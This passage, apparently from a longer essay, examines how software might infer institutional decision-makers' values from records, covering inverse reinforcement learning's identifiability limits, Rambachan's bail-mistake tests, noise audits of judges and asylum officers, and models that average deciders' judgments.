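1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit can produce *π* by running one on the other. The program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the program for *π* alone.
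2. Each degenerate pair consists of *π* and a line or two of extra code, so all three are about as short as an explanation can be.
3. A sensible pair needs more information, because it has to specify which decisions were mistakes and how large they were. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to include details like that.
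4. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function in a sensible pair gives the same behaviour from opposite values, at almost no extra length.

A preference for simplicity thus favours the degenerate pairs over the sensible one and can't distinguish the sensible one from its opposite. The third step is a conjecture, supported by argument rather than proof. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as picking the highest-scoring action take little code. That seems fair, since designing a language to favour the right answer would require already knowing that answer.

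The theorems don't affect prediction, because every pair that fits the record makes the same predictions. They also don't show that officers' values are unknowable. Council members can use what they know about people in general to dismiss the idea that the office secretly wants people to lose their homes. An engineer has to put that knowledge into the software, because a longer record won't supply it.

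### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

The maximum-entropy formula used in IRL is one such planner, but nobody thinks it describes people exactly. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how far the assumed planner can differ from the real one before the inferred reward function becomes misleading.

One measure of the distance between two reward functions runs from 0 to 1, and is 0 when both rank all possible policies in the same order. A model of behaviour is robust to a given error if the inferred reward function is guaranteed to be within some small distance of the true one, whatever the true one is. Robustness depends heavily on which part of the model is wrong.

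An error in the noise level is harmless if the same level applies to every case, because it changes only the scale of the inferred rewards, not their order.

Errors about how likely the outcomes are can be much worse. Suppose engineers infer that a certain repair is worth 1 unit to the office on average, and believe such repairs succeed half the time. They might conclude that a success is worth 2 units and a failure nothing. But a success worth 1,001 and a failure worth −999 also average 1. If repairs actually succeed 49% of the time, the first set of values gives an average of 0.98 and the second gives −19, so an office with the second set would oppose the repair. Skalse and Abate prove that if every reward function is allowed, no error in these probabilities is small enough to be safe. This example depends on extreme values like −999, which a council might reasonably exclude in advance.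 Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, but whoever restricts them has to be sure that the true one is still included.

They prove a similar result for the discount rate, the weight that a decider gives to the future. Any error in this rate, however small, can cause a large error in the inferred rewards, but only where actions affect which situation comes next. This applies to a caseworker who supports a family for two years, because each decision can change the family's later situation. It applies to an officer deciding separate applications only if spending on one leaves less money for later ones.

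A slight error in the measured behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. Under the standard model, an office that grants 51% of a certain kind of application prefers granting, and one that grants 49% prefers refusing. This is less serious than it sounds for a grants office, because it happens when the officers are close to indifferent.

| What the engineers get wrong | Separate, one-off decisions | Decisions that affect later ones |
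|---|---|---|
| How noisy the deciders are | Harmless | Harmless |
| How much the deciders discount the future | Irrelevant | Can mislead badly |
| How likely each outcome is | Can mislead badly if the values attach to outcomes | Can mislead badly |
| How often the deciders chose each option | Can reverse a weak preference | Can reverse a weak preference |
| Whether the deciders pursue what they value | Any values fit | Any values fit |

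These worst-case results show that no guarantee exists, but a typical inference may do better. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a longer treatment, cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour did produce large errors, and more accurate models reduced them. It also cites Freedman and colleagues, who found that the consequences are sometimes catastrophic when an engineer is wrong about which options the decider had, as with the exhausted budget.

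### Facts that the decider knew and the file lacks

IRL can also go wrong when the file omits relevant facts, like those that might have justified the 12 refusals among the strongest applications. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who rightly give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the dataset omits blood pressure, an analyst using ordinary IRL will infer that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes.

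Missing facts can also make the resulting software perform badly. In an example from *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a human driver reacts when the car in front brakes, but the data do not record the braking. A policy that IRL derives from those data earns half the driver's reward.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) divides the information missing from a record into facts that the expert saw but nobody logged and disturbances that affected both the situation and the expert's action without the expert seeing them. The widow's insurance payment was the first kind. The office could capture such facts by adding a box to its form, but no form would capture disturbances that the officer didn't notice.

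Benac and colleagues propose a way to estimate how much information is missing from a record. They first fit an ordinary reward function to the recorded facts. Then they hold it fixed and look for the smallest adjustment for each patient that would make the doctors' actions look close to optimal. If the doctors were acting well, the average size of these adjustments indicates how much they knew that isn't in the data.

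The estimates were about right in simulated navigation tasks, where the researchers knew what they had hidden. The adjustments averaged 1.2 and 1.1 in two tasks with one hidden fact, and 2.7 in a task with two. The researchers then applied the method to real records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. The adjustments averaged 13.7 when the only input was the time of each decision. Adding variables with little relevance to treatment barely changed the average (13.6), while using all the recorded variables cut it to 5.6. The remaining 5.6 could reflect unrecorded things that doctors saw at the bedside.

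The adjustments could equally reflect bad decisions, because the method assumes that the doctors are competent and so treats a real mistake as missing information. With the adjustments, the model matched about 90% of the treatments, compared with 63% for ordinary IRL on the full set of variables. Some of that gain comes from fitting each patient's adjustments to the same treatments that the model then matched. The method would also be less informative for a grants office than for a hospital. An intensive-care stay contains many decisions, and one hidden fact may explain several of them, but a grant file contains only one decision, so the adjustments would do little more than count the decisions that the ordinary model got wrong.

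A more direct check is to read the files. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) did this for bail decisions in Harris County, Texas. For 17 of the 21 judges, small decision trees that use at most five questions about each case could account for at least 85% of decisions. The researchers then read hearing records and other documents for a sample of the cases that nothing in the data could explain. Every one involved an error in the data or on a form, charges from outside the county, or details that the judge had mentioned but the dataset lacked. This suggests that engineers should be slow to attribute unexplained decisions to inconsistency. However, people who search a file for an explanation will often find one, and a detail that a judge mentioned may not have decided the case.

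### Narrowing the possibilities

One response to Armstrong and Mindermann is to model particular mistakes. In 2015 Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman inferred people's preferences together with their planning biases, including tendencies to look only a short way ahead and to give in to immediate rewards. Suppose the grants officers plan every autumn to replace whole roofs the next year, and every spring they pay for cheap patches instead. A standard model has to represent them as valuing patches. A model that allows for short-sightedness can instead represent them as valuing sound roofs and failing to stick to the plan, and the repeated change of mind is evidence for that reading. But the modeller has to decide in advance which biases to allow. Skalse and Abate think no model will ever include every bias, and they report that an attempt by Shah and colleagues to learn the biases from data ran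 into serious practical difficulties.

Another response is to observe the same deciders under different conditions. This helps with an ambiguity that remains even when the model of behaviour is exactly right. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, behaviour reveals the rewards in each situation only up to an arbitrary added amount, however rich the data. For one-off decisions, adding 10 to the value of both granting and refusing, for elderly applicants only, changes no decision. But it would matter if the city had to decide something new, such as whether to spend money on bringing in more elderly applicants. Skalse and Abate conclude more generally that this ambiguity is harmless while conditions stay the same, but is not guaranteed to be harmless once they change.

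Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that combining observations from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers several experts who share a reward function but face different conditions or discount the future differently. The grants office's own history has some variation of this kind. If the officers funded applications with a chance of 0.3 in years when money was plentiful, they probably refused such applications in other years because of the budget.

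Variation of this sort would not expose officers who halve every chance. They would do so in rich and poor years, whether repairs were cheap or expensive, so they would always look like accurate officers who value prevention half as much. Armstrong and Mindermann argue more generally that seeing irrational deciders in more environments need not help, because they may make the same errors in each one. Giving the officers accurate estimates would be more useful. If they then began to approve applications at 0.3, this would suggest that their beliefs had been wrong and their values had been closer to 5 than to 2.5. That conclusion still assumes that the estimates changed only what the officers believed.

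Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that some assumptions have to come from outside the data. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and which values are plausible. People make them about one another all the time, and often agree. For a grants office, we might assume that officers don't work against their own aims, or that preventing homelessness matters equally in every neighbourhood. An assumption can look technical and still be about values. Rawat and Rust, citing van der Laan and colleagues, note that rewards are fully identifiable if some known way of acting has an expected reward of zero in every situation. An engineer might meet this condition by setting the value of a refusal to zero. But a council may think that refusing someone who then loses their home is a harm, and it should have the chance to object.

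An institution has an advantage over a lone observer because it can state some of its values. If the council declares that preventing homelessness is worth five times the cost of a repair, engineers can hold that number constant and use the record to infer what the officers believed.

### Testing for mistakes in New York bail decisions

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan (2022) shows how to learn something about a decider's mistakes without knowing the decider's values. The method tests whether any preferences, combined with accurate beliefs, could explain a judge's decisions. If none could, the judge must be making systematic mistakes.

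Without further assumptions, some preferences could always explain the judge's decisions. Rambachan shows that this is true if every recorded fact about a defendant may affect the judge's preferences, or if the detained defendants might have behaved in any way had they been released. The test therefore needs an assumption about which facts may affect preferences, and some limit on how the detained defendants would have behaved. Rambachan gets that limit from New York, where cases reach judges more or less at random. More lenient judges there release some of the kinds of people whom stricter judges detain, and the behaviour of those released limits how the detained defendants could have behaved.

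The test relies on the fact that New York asks judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. A judge with accurate beliefs releases people whose risk is below some threshold, high or low, and detains the rest. The judge may know things that the file omits. But among defendants whom the judge has no reason other than risk to treat differently, no released group should fail to appear more often than a detained group would have. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 35% of the people a judge released from one group failed to appear, while at most 25% of those detained from another group would have. Then the judge could have done better by detaining more of the first group and releasing more of the second, however harsh or lenient the judge's values were.

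Rambachan applied this to arrests between November 2008 and November 2013. The main sample included 569,256 cases and 265 judges, and the tests covered the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom decided at least 5,000. A statistical model, trained on defendants whom other judges had released, sorted the cases into ten bands of predicted risk. Rambachan ran the tests under four assumptions about which facts could affect a judge's preferences, then corrected for the failures expected by chance when testing 25 judges.

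| Facts that may affect preferences | Judges who failed, before correction | Judges who failed, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Race | 12 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Race and age | 12 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 14 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

So at least 20% of these judges made decisions that no preferences of the permitted kind could explain, even if the judges discriminated by race and age. (Allowing preferences to depend on more facts should make the test easier to pass, so the higher figure in the last row presumably comes from how the tests group the cases.) The judges who failed reacted too little to the difference between defendants with very low and very high predicted risk.

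The finding also affects which decisions software should take over. Rambachan estimated what would happen if a rule based on predicted risk replaced the judges who failed. Replacing only their decisions at the extremes of risk never made results worse and improved them by up to 20%, on a measure that combines missed court dates with the number of people detained. Replacing all their decisions made results up to 25% worse under some ways of weighing the two.

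The result depends on the assumption about preferences. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, give the example of family circumstances, which a judge may learn about in court but which are not in the data. If these circumstances made defendants more likely to miss court and the judge more reluctant to detain them, a judge who made no mistakes could fail the test. Rambachan and Ludwig also point out that New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019, so the figures may not describe its current judges.

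Passing the test is weak evidence of good judgment. Grants officers who estimate every chance at half its true value would pass, because they still rank the applications correctly. But anyone who assumed their beliefs were accurate would infer from their decisions a value of 2.5 instead of the 5 they actually hold. To find the error, the office would have to ask officers to record their estimate of the chance before each decision, and later compare the estimates with what happened.

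## How much deciders in one institution disagree

So far we have mostly treated the grants officers as one person, with one set of beliefs and values. A real office has several officers, who may disagree. Suppose Officer 1 grants 60% of her applications and Officer 2 grants 40% of his. Officer 2 may be harsher, or he may cover a neighbourhood where fewer owners qualify.

Random assignment rules out the second explanation. If a clerk assigns applications by lot, each officer gets about the same mix of urgent roof repairs, tax arrears and inflated estimates, and of anything nobody recorded. Any difference in grant rates beyond chance then comes from the officers. By chance alone, two officers with identical habits who each decide 400 applications and grant about half will differ by 7 percentage points or more only about one time in 20.

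The rates also limit how often two officers would disagree about the same application. If one would grant 60% of the same 100 applications and the other 40%, they must disagree on at least 20, and could disagree on all 100 if one would grant exactly the applications the other would refuse.

Giving every decider the same files measures disagreement more directly. An essay quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2021) describes a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 cases. Each case was a short description of the offence and the defendant, so all the judges had the same information. The average sentence was seven years, and the sentences that two randomly chosen judges gave in the same case differed by more than three and a half years on average.

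### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call such an exercise a noise audit in their 2021 book *Noise*, which distinguishes several kinds of variation. Level noise is the difference in how harsh or generous deciders are on average. Pattern noise is the variation that remains after accounting for those averages, and it arises largely because deciders weigh the facts of a case differently. Occasion noise is variation in one decider's judgments from one time to another, for example because of tiredness.

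Suppose three officers read the same three applications, and each proposes a grant.

| | Roof | Wheelchair ramp | Boiler | Officer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer 1 | $7,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| Officer 2 | $4,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 | $5,000 |
| Officer 3 | $7,000 | $8,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Average for the application | $6,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 |

Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the book's formula for splitting up the total, which it calls system noise:

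(system noise)² = (level noise)² + (pattern noise)².

System noise is the square root of the average variance among the three proposals for each application. With proposals measured in thousands of dollars, the variances are 2, 6 and 2, which average 3.33, so system noise is about $1,830. Level noise is the standard deviation of the officers' averages, which is about $820, and its square is 0.67. The remaining 2.67 is the square of pattern noise, which is therefore about $1,630. A manager who compared only the officers' averages would see a fifth of the squared system noise.

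Officer 1 has the lowest average, but she proposes $1,000 more than the average for the roof. For the ramp, she proposes $3,000 less. She may always think ramps unimportant, or she may have read that file at the end of a bad day. The formula counts both as pattern noise, because pattern noise includes occasion noise. To separate them, the office would have to show her the same file again after she had forgotten it. Real records sometimes contain hints of occasion noise without such a test. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites evidence that a judge's successive decisions tend to alternate, as if the judge felt a refusal was due after several grants.

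Definitions of system noise vary between studies. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) computes it as the standard deviation of all the numbers in the grid. This gives $2,000 for the example, because it includes the differences between a roof and a boiler, which nobody would want to remove.

Two officers can have equal grant rates and still disagree about many applications. Suppose one grants every application with high need and ignores tax arrears, while the other grants every application without arrears and ignores need. If the four combinations of need and arrears are equally common, each officer grants half of the applications. They disagree about every high-need owner in arrears and every low-need owner without arrears, who together make up half of all applicants. The 50% grant rates for those two groups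 in the earlier example could have come from officers like these, each following a fixed rule. A review of *Noise* at Econlib points out that a lender can approve the right proportion of applicants and still approve some bad ones and reject some good ones.

If the office assigned cases at random, comparing officers' rates within each combination would reveal this difference, but not disagreements about facts missing from the file. Pattern noise can be much larger than level noise. In *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026) attributed 11.5% of the variance in ratings of biomedical papers to raters' severity and 49.5% to how they weighed a paper's qualities. However, the raters had chosen the papers and labelled those qualities themselves.

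### Bail hearings in Harris County

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* examined how magistrates in Harris County, which includes Houston, weigh facts in real bail decisions. Under a 2019 court settlement, the county releases most people arrested for misdemeanours without a bail hearing. More serious cases, such as domestic violence or a new offence by someone already awaiting trial, still go before a magistrate. After hearing the prosecutor and the public defender, the magistrate can grant a personal bond, which is a promise to return to court, or require a secured bond, which the defendant must pay for before release. The study covered 22,361 decisions made between 2020 and January 2025, and the magistrates granted personal bonds in 17.5% of them.

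For each magistrate, the researchers found every small decision tree that fitted the record almost as well as the best one. The number of such trees ranged from a handful to more than a thousand per magistrate. Each magistrate's best tree matched between about 60% and 99% of their decisions. The researchers classed a decision as unexplainable when every tree in the magistrate's set got it wrong. These decisions made up between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's cases, and about 18% of all cases.

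The researchers checked a sample of 100 of these decisions against hearing records and traced all of them to errors or gaps in the data. On one form, someone had ticked the boxes for both kinds of bond. One defendant had missed an earlier court date and said he had been in custody elsewhere at the time. The magistrate took this explanation into account, but the dataset did not include it. In another example, two men faced the same class of family assault charge, but only the man whose attack was much less serious got a personal bond. To tell whether such details explain the trees' failures, the researchers would also need to check how common these details are in cases that the trees predicted correctly.

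The 85% figure for 17 of the 21 magistrates comes from new trees, which the researchers fitted after removing the unexplainable decisions. This inflates the figure, because those were the decisions that such trees could not predict. A rule that always refused a personal bond would match 82.5% of the full record. To keep such a rule from scoring well, the researchers gave grants and refusals equal weight in fitting and reported balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two. Always refusing would score only 50% on that measure, whereas the tree for Magistrate 4 scored about 93%. Most magistrates still seem to follow fairly simple rules in most of their cases.

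The magistrates do not follow the same rules. The trees for Magistrate 16 were wrong on about 6% of that magistrate's own cases, but their error rates rose sharply on cases decided by Magistrates 1 and 8. The trees for Magistrate 2, however, did almost as well on Magistrate 3's cases as on Magistrate 2's own, although they were wrong about a quarter of the time on both. The defendant's age mattered for all 21 magistrates, but they used it differently. When the defendant was 24 or younger, the trees for Magistrates 4 and 9 predicted opposite decisions 94% of the time. Homelessness and gender mattered much more to Magistrate 6 than to Magistrate 4.

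No two magistrates decided the same case, so the researchers compared similar cases. About a thousand times for each pair of magistrates, they took a case decided by one and found two similar cases, one decided by the same magistrate and one by the other. Similar cases got the same decision 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided both, but only about 55% of the time when different magistrates did.

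The researchers call 55% close to random guessing, which they take to be 50%. But deciders who refuse most cases will often agree by chance. Two magistrates who each granted a random 17.5% of cases would agree 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175²). Real magistrates agreed less often than that, presumably because the sampling gave some magistrates or kinds of case more weight than they have in the whole record. The 55% is therefore hard to interpret alone, and the gap between the two figures is more informative.

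The study gives good evidence that these magistrates weigh facts differently, but the gap is a less reliable measure of how much a defendant's outcome depends on which magistrate hears the case. Removing the unexplainable decisions took out cases in which magistrates departed from their usual patterns, which probably made them look more consistent with themselves. The magistrates also heard somewhat different cases. A model trained to guess from the facts of a case which magistrate had heard it was 12.7% accurate, with all magistrates weighted equally, compared with 4.8% by chance. Immigration holds, poverty and certain offences were among the facts that varied most between caseloads. Matching similar cases corrects for some of these differences, but only for facts in the dataset.

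### Asylum and parole

Immigration judges in the US decide whether people who say they face persecution at home may stay. *Refugee Roulette* (Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag, 2007) found that an applicant's chances depended strongly on having a lawyer, and also on the judge's gender and previous career. JURIST (2007) reported that applicants from China had a 76% chance of winning in the Orlando court and a 7% chance in Atlanta. The applicants in the two cities may have differed in other ways, so comparisons between judges in the same court are more convincing, because a clerk assigns each case to a judge at random, as *Refugee Roulette* emphasises.

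Large differences within courts have persisted. The nonprofit research project TRAC publishes asylum denial rates for individual judges, averaged over about six years. In a 2024 TRAC report, reprinted by Punjab Outlook as *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges*, the rates in San Francisco ranged from 1.3% to 91.6%. If the judges at the two ends had heard the same mix of cases, they would have disagreed on at least 90% of them. According to TRAC (2025), one New York judge denied 16.4% of claims, compared with 39% for the whole New York court. In TRAC's newest edition, which runs to June 2026, one Houston judge denied 98.7%, compared with 86.1% for that court and 62.9% for the country.

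These averages reflect differences between cases and years as well as between judges. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) warns that a judge's rate also depends on current policy, the types of case on the docket, and whether the applicants are in detention. Policy has changed a great deal, and three-quarters of the 130 judges who decided cases throughout 2021 to 2026 denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021. Only 322 of the 743 judges who decided asylum cases in the 2026 fiscal year had served before President Trump returned to office, and judges who decided cases only in 2026 will look harsh beside those whose averages go back to 2021.

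Disagreement may now be falling for reasons that have little to do with better judgment. In June 2026, judges granted only 5.5% of claims. Two judges who each grant 5.5% of the same claims can disagree on at most 11% of them, however differently they think. The Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum* reports that the administration has also removed judges with high grant rates, which would narrow the range even if the remaining judges decided cases as before. A court can become more uniform and still become less accurate if its bias grows enough, because average squared error, by the book's formula, equals bias² + noise².

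Researchers can avoid mistaking changes over time for differences between deciders by comparing only those who worked in the same place at the same time. Hong (2023), in *Project Recon*, did this with the transcripts of 35,105 California parole hearings held from 2007 to 2019 for people serving life sentences. A commissioner who sits mainly at a maximum-security prison will grant parole less often than one who doesn't, even if they think alike. But Hong argues that within one prison and one year, commissioners are assigned to cases almost at random, because the assignment depends mostly on the month of the hearing.

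A computer therefore reshuffled the hearings among the commissioners at each prison in each year, 10,000 times, keeping each commissioner's number of hearings the same. This gave the range of grant rates each commissioner might have had by luck. The actual rates of 14 of the 52 commissioners fell outside their ranges, even after a correction for testing so many commissioners. The other 38 may still have disagreed with one another. Some had heard as few as 50 cases, which makes their ranges wide, and the test looks only at overall grant rates, so it can't detect disagreement between commissioners who grant equally often but to different people.

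### When variation is not error

According to The Conversation, Kahneman describes noise as "the variability where you don't want it". He accepts that diversity of opinion is often useful, but thinks courts and insurance underwriters should decide consistently. An institution may disagree. Before the settlement, Harris County set bail from a written schedule that started at $500 and rose with the charges and the defendant's record. Hearings lasted a minute or two, and magistrates nearly always followed the schedule. That system was consistent, and it kept people in jail because they couldn't pay. The settlement gave magistrates discretion to consider each defendant's circumstances. Different circumstances are a good reason to treat two defendants differently, but they don't explain why the same defendant should get a different decision from another magistrate.

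Trying to remove all variation can also do harm. Immigration law scholar Stephen Legomsky, whose response to the asylum study appears in WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, warned against drastic remedies and argued that some inconsistency has to be tolerated. Schoenholtz and colleagues did not want quotas either, and recommended better training and stronger, more independent appeals. Under a quota, judges would have equal grant rates but might still grant asylum to quite different people.

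Deciders may also know facts that the record omits. Such facts may explain why an officer refused an applicant who looks strong on paper, but they can't easily explain why one officer refuses twice as many applicants as another. Random assignment gives both officers about the same number of applicants with unrecorded facts in their favour. The exception is when one officer is better at discovering these facts, perhaps because she visits the houses.

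Strictness can reflect values, because a stricter bail judge may simply detain people at a lower level of risk. If this were the only difference between judges, a stricter one would detain the same people as a lenient one plus the next most dangerous. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this with the New York data that Rambachan later used. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the additional people stricter judges detained came from all levels of risk, as predicted by an algorithm. So the judges were not applying different cutoffs to the algorithm's ranking. They may have ranked defendants by facts that the algorithm lacked, or ranked them badly.

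Outcomes can help to decide between these explanations. If judges depart from an algorithm's advice because they know something relevant, their departures should lead to better results than following the advice would have. Angelova and colleagues found that this was true of some bail judges but not others. Adding details from the case reports that the algorithm had not used made the more successful judges' decisions easier to predict, which suggests that those judges had been using them. The more successful judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The less successful ones were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will miss court or reoffend. The study covered only 62 judges, and the method needs an outcome that everyone accepts as a fair test, which bail more or less has but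 asylum doesn't.

The grants office could learn a good deal about why its officers disagree without outcome data. It could give all of them the same 50 complete files, ask for a decision and reasons on each, and repeat the exercise six months later with the files in a different order. If an officer decides the same file differently the second time, that is occasion noise. If the officers agree in this exercise but seem to disagree in the ordinary record, the record is probably missing facts that they use. If they disagree with each other but each gives the same answers six months later, they are applying different rules, and their reasons may show what those rules are. The council could then say which rules it would accept. It might accept more than one, for instance on whether a wheelchair ramp is an essential repair, but it would have to be willing to tell applicants that the answer depends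 on which officer handles their file.

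## What averaging the deciders produces

An office can train one model on all its officers' decisions without settling their disagreements. The model will treat identical files identically, which the officers don't. This is an improvement if the officers differed mostly at random, but if they were applying different rules, the model may apply a mixture that none of them would recognise.

### Copies that beat the judge

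Judgmental bootstrapping replaces a judge with a weighted sum fitted to the judge's own past verdicts, and the sum can predict better than the judge. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a 1971 test on graduate admissions to the psychology department at the University of Oregon. In spring 1969, professors rated 111 students who had entered the programme between 1964 and 1967. Dawes then checked how well various methods would have predicted those ratings. All the weighted sums used the same three facts: an admissions test score, college grades, and how selective the student's college had been.

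| Method | Correlation with the later ratings |
|---|---|
| The admissions committee's own ratings | 0.19 |
| Weights fitted to the committee's ratings (bootstrapping) | 0.25 |
| Weights fitted to half the students' later ratings, tested on the rest | 0.38 |
| Random weights, on average | 0.39 |
| Equal weights | 0.48 |

A correlation of 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 would be none, so all the methods did rather badly, but the copy of the committee did better than the committee itself. The committee's figure is unreliable because it covers only 23 of the students, as the committee kept changing its rating scale, and because the people it rated lowest never entered the programme, which tends to weaken the correlation. But the same pattern appeared elsewhere. At the University of Illinois, 80 students each predicted the first-year grades of 90 others, and all 80 did worse than models of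 their own predictions. The same was true of 26 out of 29 clinical psychologists making a psychiatric diagnosis.

In 1971 Dawes thought the reason was that people apply sound principles inconsistently. A committee member may weigh grades and test scores sensibly but also be influenced by a headache, or by having just read three brilliant applications. In a noise audit, this variation is called occasion noise. The fitted weights keep the principles and remove the noise, provided that it is unrelated to the facts in the file.

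A year later, Dawes (1972) took this back in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, writing "I was wrong." A research assistant had generated 10,000 sets of random weights for each dataset, fixing only their direction, so that better grades always counted in an applicant's favour. On average these did about as well as the models of the judges, and at Oregon they did much better. The models may therefore have beaten the judges because any consistent sum of relevant facts does better than a person, rather than because they had captured the judges' expertise.

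Random weights do so well because quite different weights give similar rankings. If grades and test scores are unrelated, a sum that counts grades double has a correlation of 0.80 with one that counts test scores double. A grants model might therefore beat the officers at predicting which repairs will last, and its weights could still be a poor guide to what the officers care about.

### Simulating a vote of the whole court

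A model of one judge can remove only that judge's own inconsistency. Laqueur and Copus (2020), in *Machines Finding Injustice*, also want to remove the luck of which judge hears the case. They imagine a court where every judge votes on every case several times, at different times of day and after her football team's wins and losses, and the combined votes decide. No court could do this in practice. Their substitute, "synthetic crowdsourcing", is a machine-learning model trained on the court's past decisions. Its inputs include the facts of each case but leave out the judge's identity, the time of day, the weather and the results of the preceding cases. Its prediction for a given kind of case therefore averages over all of these.

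Laqueur and Copus illustrate the idea with three types of case. People with type X cases win 90% of the time, and lose only when the judge is generally harsh, is in a harsh mood, or feels that a refusal is due after five favourable rulings. People with type Y cases win 10% of the time, for the opposite reasons. Type Z cases are contested, and people win half of them. A court that wants to correct mistakes should review the losses in X and the wins in Y.

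To rank decisions for review, Laqueur and Copus give each one a "degree of error":

degree of error = |*d* − *p*|,

where *d* is 1 for a favourable decision and 0 for an unfavourable one, and *p* is the predicted chance of a favourable one. If the model gives an asylum claim a 95% chance, a grant scores 0.05 and a refusal scores 0.95. In the simplified record of 400 grant decisions, the 12 refusals among the strongest applications and the 12 awards among the weakest would each score 0.88. A supervisor with time to reread 24 files would start with those. The next 200 files, from the two evenly split groups, all score 0.50, so the model can't say which of them to read first.

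The proposal leaves every decision to people. A court might read high-scoring cases more carefully before deciding whether to hear an appeal, and charge higher fees for appeals in low-scoring ones. A false alarm would then waste only a reviewer's time, but there could be many of them. Laqueur and Copus treat the score as the estimated share of judges who would have decided differently. That is right only if the record contains everything the judges considered, and the Harris County bail data did not.

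The score also can't detect a mistake that all the judges make. In a separate study of New York's parole board, Laqueur and Copus estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without any increase in arrests. A model trained on that board's decisions would probably treat many of the needless refusals as normal and put some of the rare releases at the top of the list for review.

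Laqueur and Copus accept that their method works within the court's own outlook. They count a decision as mistaken if most of the court's judges would think so, and they aim to help courts pursue their own idea of justice. The result is the standard the judges apply in practice, with the variation between individual judges removed. The court might or might not endorse that standard.

### When more votes help

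Their case for the simulated vote rests partly on the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about questions that have a right answer. The theorem assumes that each voter is right more than half the time and that the votes are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If voters are usually wrong, the majority becomes more likely to be wrong as the group grows.

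| Number of voters | Majority is right, if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority is right, if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Laqueur and Copus note that not every voter has to be right more than half the time, as long as the voters' average accuracy is above one half. A shared error can still bring that average below one half. For example, if all officers estimate the chance of homelessness at half its true value, they would wrongly refuse the same applications, and adding a hundred officers with the same training would not correct this.

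Independence is also doubtful. Officers learn from one another and read the same incomplete file, so an estimate that misleads one of them will probably mislead the rest. The philosopher Franz Dietrich, whom Laqueur and Copus cite, argued in 2008 that the theorem's two conditions are never justified together. In a grants office, the officers' errors on a given file may be independent, but if the file is misleading, each officer is more likely to be wrong than right. Across all files, officers may usually be right, but their errors will cluster on the misleading ones.

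The theorem also applies only when the question has a right answer. Laqueur and Copus mention the statistician Francis Galton's report on a fair where 800 people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess came within a pound of the true weight. Anyone could check the ox's weight, but there is no right answer to whether a wheelchair ramp is an "essential repair" until the council gives one, so polling more officers would show only what most of them think.

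### How the rota sets the standard

Even as a poll of the officers, the model can be misleading, because some officers decide more cases than others. Suppose Officer A grants 80% of applications for ramps and Officer B grants 20%. If A handles 75% of these applications, the pooled rate is

0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%.

Software that grants a request whenever the predicted chance of approval exceeds one half will then approve every ramp. If B handles 75% of them instead, the pooled approval rate is 35% and the same software will refuse every ramp.

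| Share of ramp applications handled by Officer A | Pooled grant rate | Software with a 50% cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 65% | Grants all |
| 51% | 50.6% | Grants all |
| 49% | 49.4% | Refuses all |
| 25% | 35% | Refuses all |

Each officer's views stay the same from row to row. Two weeks of sick leave could move the office from the second row to the third, and so determine whether the city pays for ramps from then on. The software is also more extreme than either officer, since even B approved one ramp in five.

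The rota affects the review list too. Where A has most of the cases, a refusal by B scores 0.65 and a grant by A scores 0.35, so a supervisor would spend more time checking B. With the opposite rota, A's grants would look like the mistakes. The problem could arise wherever outcomes depend on who decides, as Hong found they did at California's parole hearings.

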